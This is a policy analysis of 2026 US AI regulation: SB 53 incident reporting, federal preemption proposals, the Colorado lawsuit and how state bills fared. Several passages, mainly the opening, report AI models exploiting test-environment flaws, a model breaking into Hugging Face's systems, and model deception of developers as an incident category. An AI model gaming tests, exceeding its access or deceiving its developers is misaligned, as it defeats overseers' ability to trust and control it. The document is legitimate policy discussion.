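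The item about controls could produce very many reports. Models often take forbidden shortcuts in tests, and most of these are harmless. If a developer ran 141,000 tests and a model got around some control in one of every thousand, the developer would have 141 incidents to report from that batch alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a review that found flaws in the company's own test environments that models had exploited, though without compromising any outside system. An official who received every such case separately might miss the important one. Arnold and Llerena would let companies group lesser incidents into periodic reports, which seems sensible, provided that escapes into the outside world still require separate reports.

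OpenAI has asked for a narrower change. In August it urged California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, but only for conduct that could bypass an outside organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not stolen weights, nor the early signs from May if the models had not yet threatened anyone else's systems.

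In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, examined how to put SB 53 into practice. It presents the law as a response to a dilemma, in which governments that act too early may lock in bad rules and those that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose what they find, and public bodies check their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step and says that California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

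The events of 2026 support both halves of that judgment. They produced exactly the kind of evidence that the law was meant to collect, but most of it came from voluntary announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic. The checking is also weaker than the report's title suggests, since SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power of its own to investigate a report. (Some of the people who worked on the report have since moved to that office, to Anthropic and to OpenAI, so it had unusually well-placed contributors, if not entirely disinterested ones.)

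Scott Wiener told KQED that he still thinks SB 53 is strong, but that he doesn't consider the work finished. Governor Newsom went further on 18 September, when he ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Their November report recommended expanding reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

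Changing the definition requires a new law, and a new legislature takes office on 7 December. Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law, but hasn't said which incidents that would include.

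## Federal preemption and the fates of the two kinds of law

California may widen its incident-reporting rule in 2027, but before then Congress could preempt state laws on the whole subject, meaning that federal law would displace them. In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to block nearly every state law on AI. By the summer of 2026, the main House proposals focused on the catastrophe laws, which had done better in state legislatures than laws on discrimination.

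### What Congress can do and a president can't

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject by saying so in a statute. Federal law also overrides a state law if a company can't obey both. Some federal laws set only a floor, such as the federal minimum wage, which still lets states require employers to pay more. Others set a ceiling, which stops states from adding requirements. Most of the argument over AI preemption is about ceilings.

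An executive order can't repeal a state law. It directs federal officials and doesn't bind state officials such as California's attorney general. A president can tell the Justice Department to sue a state, or tell an agency to use powers that Congress has given it, some of which let the agency displace state law by regulation. But Congress has not given the president a general power to cancel state AI laws, and California's SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after President Trump signed an order against such laws.

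### The moratorium and the executive order

The first attempt at federal preemption was a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. It would have restricted states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The moratorium would have displaced both kinds of law, since frontier laws regulate AI models and hiring software is an automated decision system. Negotiators shortened it to five years, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had been signed yet, so the moratorium would have blocked both before they took effect.

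Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) on 11 December 2025. It names only one state's law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it warns "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid different outcomes for protected groups.

That is a poor description of the 2024 Colorado act, which required reasonable care against *unlawful* discrimination, not equal results. If a bank's software predicted defaults accurately but rejected more women than men, the bank could still have defended its use of the software by showing a legitimate business need, as older discrimination law allows. A more reasonable form of the worry is that a cautious bank might have adjusted the scores anyway to avoid a lawsuit.

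Although the order names only Colorado, several of its instructions fit the catastrophe laws too.

| Instruction | Kind of state law it fits best |
|---|---|
| The Justice Department must set up a task force to sue over state AI laws | Both |
| The Commerce Department must list laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" | Discrimination |
| Commerce must also list laws that may force disclosures in breach of the Constitution | Catastrophe |
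| The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deception displaces laws about truthful outputs | Discrimination |
| The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard that displaces conflicting state laws | Catastrophe |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of disclosure duties, so a national disclosure standard could conflict with them. But it is unclear whether the Federal Communications Commission has any authority over AI developers. Congress gave it power over telephone, broadcast and cable companies, and a court might well decide that this power does not extend to AI models.

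The order also puts states' federal funding at risk. States with laws on Commerce's list would lose some of their remaining federal broadband funding, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law. These measures could put real pressure on a small state, but they would not repeal its law.

Finally, the order called for draft legislation that would not preempt state laws on child safety, data centers or the state's own use of AI. That list of exceptions includes neither discrimination nor catastrophic risk.

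The White House published its recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the central request, which is to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". The National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* summarizes three limits the administration wanted:

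- States should not regulate AI development, because of its effects on interstate commerce and national security.
- They should not unduly burden lawful uses of AI.
- They should not penalize developers when somebody else uses their models unlawfully.

The limit on regulating development would displace all three catastrophe laws. The limit on burdening lawful uses could displace a law like Colorado's, depending on what counts as an undue burden. The limit on penalties would also help a frontier developer if an employer used its model to discriminate.

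The White House would let states keep "generally applicable" laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. That phrase appears in many preemption proposals, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that experts disagree about what it means. At a minimum, it describes a law that doesn't single out AI, so SB 53 probably wouldn't qualify. An old ban on hiring discrimination would qualify more easily. Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act are in between, since they mention AI specifically but belong to a general civil rights law.

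### Bills that would replace the catastrophe laws

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, not yet a formal bill (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would have put most of the states' frontier rules into federal law and barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office says that laws on the use or deployment of AI would survive, along with general laws and ordinary lawsuits for injury.

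The draft would have displaced SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but not most discrimination laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that development and deployment can't be cleanly separated. Developers control the training data and fine-tuning, so fixing a biased model is development work. The draft would probably have stopped Illinois, for example, from requiring companies to test general-purpose models for bias before release. No American law clearly imposes that duty now, and the draft would have kept states from imposing it for three years without creating a federal requirement.

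The draft also defines catastrophic risk slightly differently from the states. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, its definition has no single-incident rule, so it could more easily cover a series of linked attacks. Developers would have to report incidents such as the theft of model weights even if they caused no harm. The list of reportable incidents leaves out deception by a model, however, so a model that misled its developer might go unreported.

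In June, OpenAI proposed adopting the state frontier laws' rules nationally and then displacing the state versions. Under this proposal, the catastrophe laws would end as state laws, but much of their content would survive. A law on hiring software would be unaffected.

Preemption drew most of the criticism of the Obernolte–Trahan draft. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) ranks the draft's frontier rules as the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but argues that the preemption clause makes the draft harmful on balance. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

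On 23 July the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a revised preemption clause. Its rules on audits, incident reports and risk assessments would replace those of the states, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to a statement on Capitol Releases, the bill would preempt state law only on the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal rules address. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version.

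| Proposal | Would it displace catastrophe laws? | Would it displace discrimination laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Yes | Those that unduly burden lawful uses |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Yes, for three years | Mostly no, but duties on developers are at risk |
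| OpenAI's proposal, June 2026 | Yes, after adopting their rules nationally | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes, where federal rules cover the same risks | No |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Apparently | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Some state laws, wording under revision | Unclear |

Senate negotiators were considering tougher duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of talks among John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The bill would also override state AI laws, but its text had not been published, so nobody outside the talks could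 tell which ones.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential version of Anthropic's draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so the published text supports only tentative conclusions.

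### Colorado in court

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, arguing that the state's 2024 AI discrimination law violated the Constitution. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order.

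The Justice Department argued that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It objected to the requirement that companies guard against unintentional disparate impact, which the department thinks would push them to treat people differently by race and sex. It also objected that the act exempted some efforts to increase diversity from its definition of discrimination, and so allowed one kind of unequal treatment while forbidding others.

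The objection to the diversity exemption is narrower than the objection to disparate impact and probably easier to win. Colorado could have removed the exemption and kept the rest of the law. The objection to disparate impact would apply to federal employment law too, which has banned unjustified disparate impact for decades. A company can also respond to such an impact without sorting anyone by race, for example by dropping a test that doesn't predict job performance.

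No judge had settled these questions when Colorado replaced the act in May, with the suit still pending. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had already agreed to stop enforcement, according to Cole's *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, and all sides had asked the court to suspend the deadlines. On 27 April a magistrate judge barred penalties for violations up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The new act has no duty of care against discrimination, so much of the original complaint no longer applies.

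Nobody seems to have brought a comparable case against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, but someone still could. A developer could argue that compulsory safety reports violate its freedom of speech, or that California is regulating business outside its borders. The second argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how pigs must be raised, even in other states, if their meat is sold in California.

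### The record in the states

Three states have passed catastrophe laws. Anthropic supported SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act when Governor Hochul signed it, though they also asked for a federal law. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Michigan's bill has stalled. A 2026 Virginia bill would have set up a licensing system for independent auditors of AI, but the version that passed only ordered a study.

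The discrimination bills did worse, but their record is more varied than a list of defeats.

In 2025, Virginia's legislature narrowly passed HB 2094, a bill that resembled Colorado's 2024 act. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March. He argued that it would reduce jobs and investment and burden smaller companies, and that existing laws covered discrimination.

Connecticut's Senate passed broad AI bills in 2024 and 2025, but the House never voted on either. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, had opposed them as too much regulation too early. In 2026 the state enacted a different AI law, SB 5. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, one of its provisions requires employers to disclose whether mass layoffs are related to AI.

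**California.** Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's two bills on automated decisions failed in 2024 and 2025. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated decisions and have a human review some of them. He objected that the notice rules would apply even to businesses using harmless tools. Some state agency regulations on automated decisions have since taken effect.

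**Colorado.** The state passed the most complete law of all, delayed it and then replaced it with a lighter one.

Illinois is the main exception. Its legislature passed the Human Rights Act amendments in 2024, and they took effect on schedule.

### Why the outcomes differed

One explanation is that a catastrophe law imposes costs on a few AI developers, while a discrimination law imposes them on thousands of employers, banks, hospitals and landlords. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reassured businesses that the federal draft's frontier duties wouldn't apply to most companies that only use AI. Such businesses have little reason to lobby their state legislators.

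A law whose costs fall on only a few companies isn't always easier to pass. Large companies with a lot at stake can organize more easily than thousands of small ones, and they can afford more lobbyists. By that reasoning, catastrophe laws should have been harder to pass than laws covering businesses that deploy AI. The likelier advantage of those businesses is that every legislator's district has some, while most districts have no frontier developer.

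The bills also differed in how much they required. Sorting them by both features gives a rough test.

| | Lighter duties | Heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| A few developers pay | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act became law | Newsom vetoed SB 1047; New York cut back its first RAISE Act; Illinois passed SB 315 with audits |
| Many businesses pay | Illinois's hiring amendments and Colorado's 2026 act became law; Newsom vetoed SB 7 | Virginia's, Connecticut's and California's broad bills failed; Colorado repealed its 2024 act |

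Four of the five lighter measures became law and lasted, but only one of the heavier ones did. Within each column, measures that applied to a few developers did somewhat better than those that applied to many businesses. So the weight of the duties seems to matter most, though the number of companies covered also matters. The table has only about a dozen measures, and some could go in a different column. For example, SB 315 is mostly a disclosure law with an audit added, and moving it would make weight look even more important.

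Looking only at the frontier bills, CSIS similarly concluded that the most demanding bills failed and the ones that passed resembled what leading companies already did. A developer that already publishes a safety framework loses little when the state requires it to. Most employers, by contrast, weren't already doing annual impact assessments of their hiring software.

The politics of race and bias explain the federal government's behavior better than the states'. The executive order criticizes "ideological bias". Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said models shouldn't have to alter truthful output "to comply with DEI". xAI's lawsuit also fits this explanation, since the company has to comply with SB 53 as a frontier developer but sued over Colorado's law in April.

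This explanation doesn't fit Democrats well at the state level. They controlled the legislature and governorship in Colorado and Connecticut, and Newsom is a Democrat. Their stated objections were mostly about cost and innovation. Colorado's lawmakers had also postponed their act in August 2025, before the executive order was issued. The lawsuit can't have started their retreat, though it may have hurried them, since senators introduced the replacement four days after the court paused the old act.

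Texas offers better evidence that the politics of bias played a role. Lawmakers there began with a bill much like Colorado's, but the one they enacted in June 2025 forbids only intentional discrimination. A disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove a violation. But the final bill also put far lighter duties on businesses, so lawmakers had reasons of both cost and ideology to prefer it.

The catastrophe laws are so similar because developers want a single, light rule. New York rewrote its act to match California's after industry lobbying, and OpenAI's June proposal would have applied the same model nationwide. Developers' preference explains much less about whether such laws pass, since SB 53 passed even though TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it at its last hearing. It also doesn't explain the fate of the discrimination bills, which failed mainly over their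 effects on other businesses.

Fear of the 2026 models can't have caused SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because both laws came first. CSIS traces the change of mood in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Newsom had signed SB 53 seven months earlier, and Hochul had signed the RAISE Act four months earlier. The fear might have helped SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July 2026, but legislators in Illinois and Michigan had already proposed independent audits by late 2025.

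The 2026 models changed federal politics. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing the security risks and trying to preempt state safety laws. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, talked publicly about making companies prove that powerful models were safe before release, but the order that followed in June created only a voluntary program. Ted Cruz's position changed more visibly. In 2025 he led the Senate push for the moratorium, and by September 2026 he was negotiating a bill that would let the government block models.

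### Whether SB 53 would do as a national law

SB 53 was the obvious starting point for a federal law, since it was already in force and some developers liked it. In November 2025, ARI praised it as a first step but argued it would be "woefully inadequate" for the whole country. ARI listed four things SB 53 lacked, which later federal proposals supplied to different degrees.

| What ARI wanted in a federal law | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft | Senate negotiators' draft, as reported |
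|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks on compliance | None required | Licensed auditors, every six months | Still in dispute |
| Minimum safety standards | None | Auditors judge whether safeguards are adequate | Duty to design against catastrophic risk |
| Updates without a new statute | Yearly advice only | Commerce can make rules, but only advise on key definitions | Not public |
| Emergency powers | None | Extra audits and court injunctions | Government could block a release |

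On standards, ARI argued that SB 53 would let a company publish a framework that amounts to "we do essentially nothing" about a risk. ARI added that a developer could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty to reduce it. The second claim is slightly too strong, because the developer would have to act if it had promised to in its current framework, though the law doesn't require that promise.

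ARI presented the RAISE Act as the better template because it required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable risks. The bill did both when it first passed, but the final version mostly follows SB 53, so New York doesn't have the kind of law ARI favored either.

The difficulty of updating federal law is the strongest reason to treat a national law differently from a state one. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct SB 53 if the 10^26 threshold goes out of date. Congress might take years to make the same correction, even if everyone agreed on it. If its law also barred the states from acting, nobody could fix the threshold in the meantime. ARI therefore wanted a federal agency to have the power to change which models, developers and incidents the law covers.

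This is an argument against using SB 53 as a ceiling, but it doesn't make SB 53 a bad state law or a bad federal floor. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that left states free to go further. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which concentrate on catastrophe, as well as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which work mainly on everyday harms. Groups that might disagree about the harm threshold agreed that Congress shouldn't replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

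Supporters of a single national rule argue that because a company trains one model and releases it everywhere, the strictest state can end up setting policy for people who never voted there. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the United States to fall behind China (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Ball, a former White House adviser who wrote a model statute, argues that conflicting rules on how models are trained and released fragment safety practices and especially hurt start-ups. His statute would let states keep their laws on the use of AI, including civil rights and consumer protection laws.

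The patchwork of state frontier AI laws is not very burdensome yet. A developer that meets New York's deadlines for incident reports also meets those of the other two states, and start-ups below the revenue threshold are exempt from most of the duties. The complaint about a patchwork applies better to discrimination law, because Colorado's and California's rules differ even on which software they cover. The FRONTIER Act would nonetheless leave the discrimination rules in place and replace the frontier AI rules, which already match.

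A better reason for a federal law is that the federal government can do things states can't do well, such as having its weapons experts test models against classified information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center and let it pay technical experts more than normal government rates.

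Federal fines could also be larger. Under the draft, each day of a violation would count separately, with a fine of up to $1 million a day. A developer that left its framework unpublished for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. California might treat the same lapse as one violation and fine the developer no more than $1 million. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that state fines could sometimes be larger, because a state could fine a company for several different violations on the same day.

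Congress could get most of these benefits from a federal floor. A ceiling adds uniformity, which matters more if state laws are about to diverge, as they would if Massachusetts required outside tests of dangerous capabilities. A ceiling does more harm if the federal rule is weak or becomes outdated. The June draft's three-year limit partly addressed this problem, since Congress would have had to renew the ban on state laws or let it lapse.

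By late September the Senate talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).
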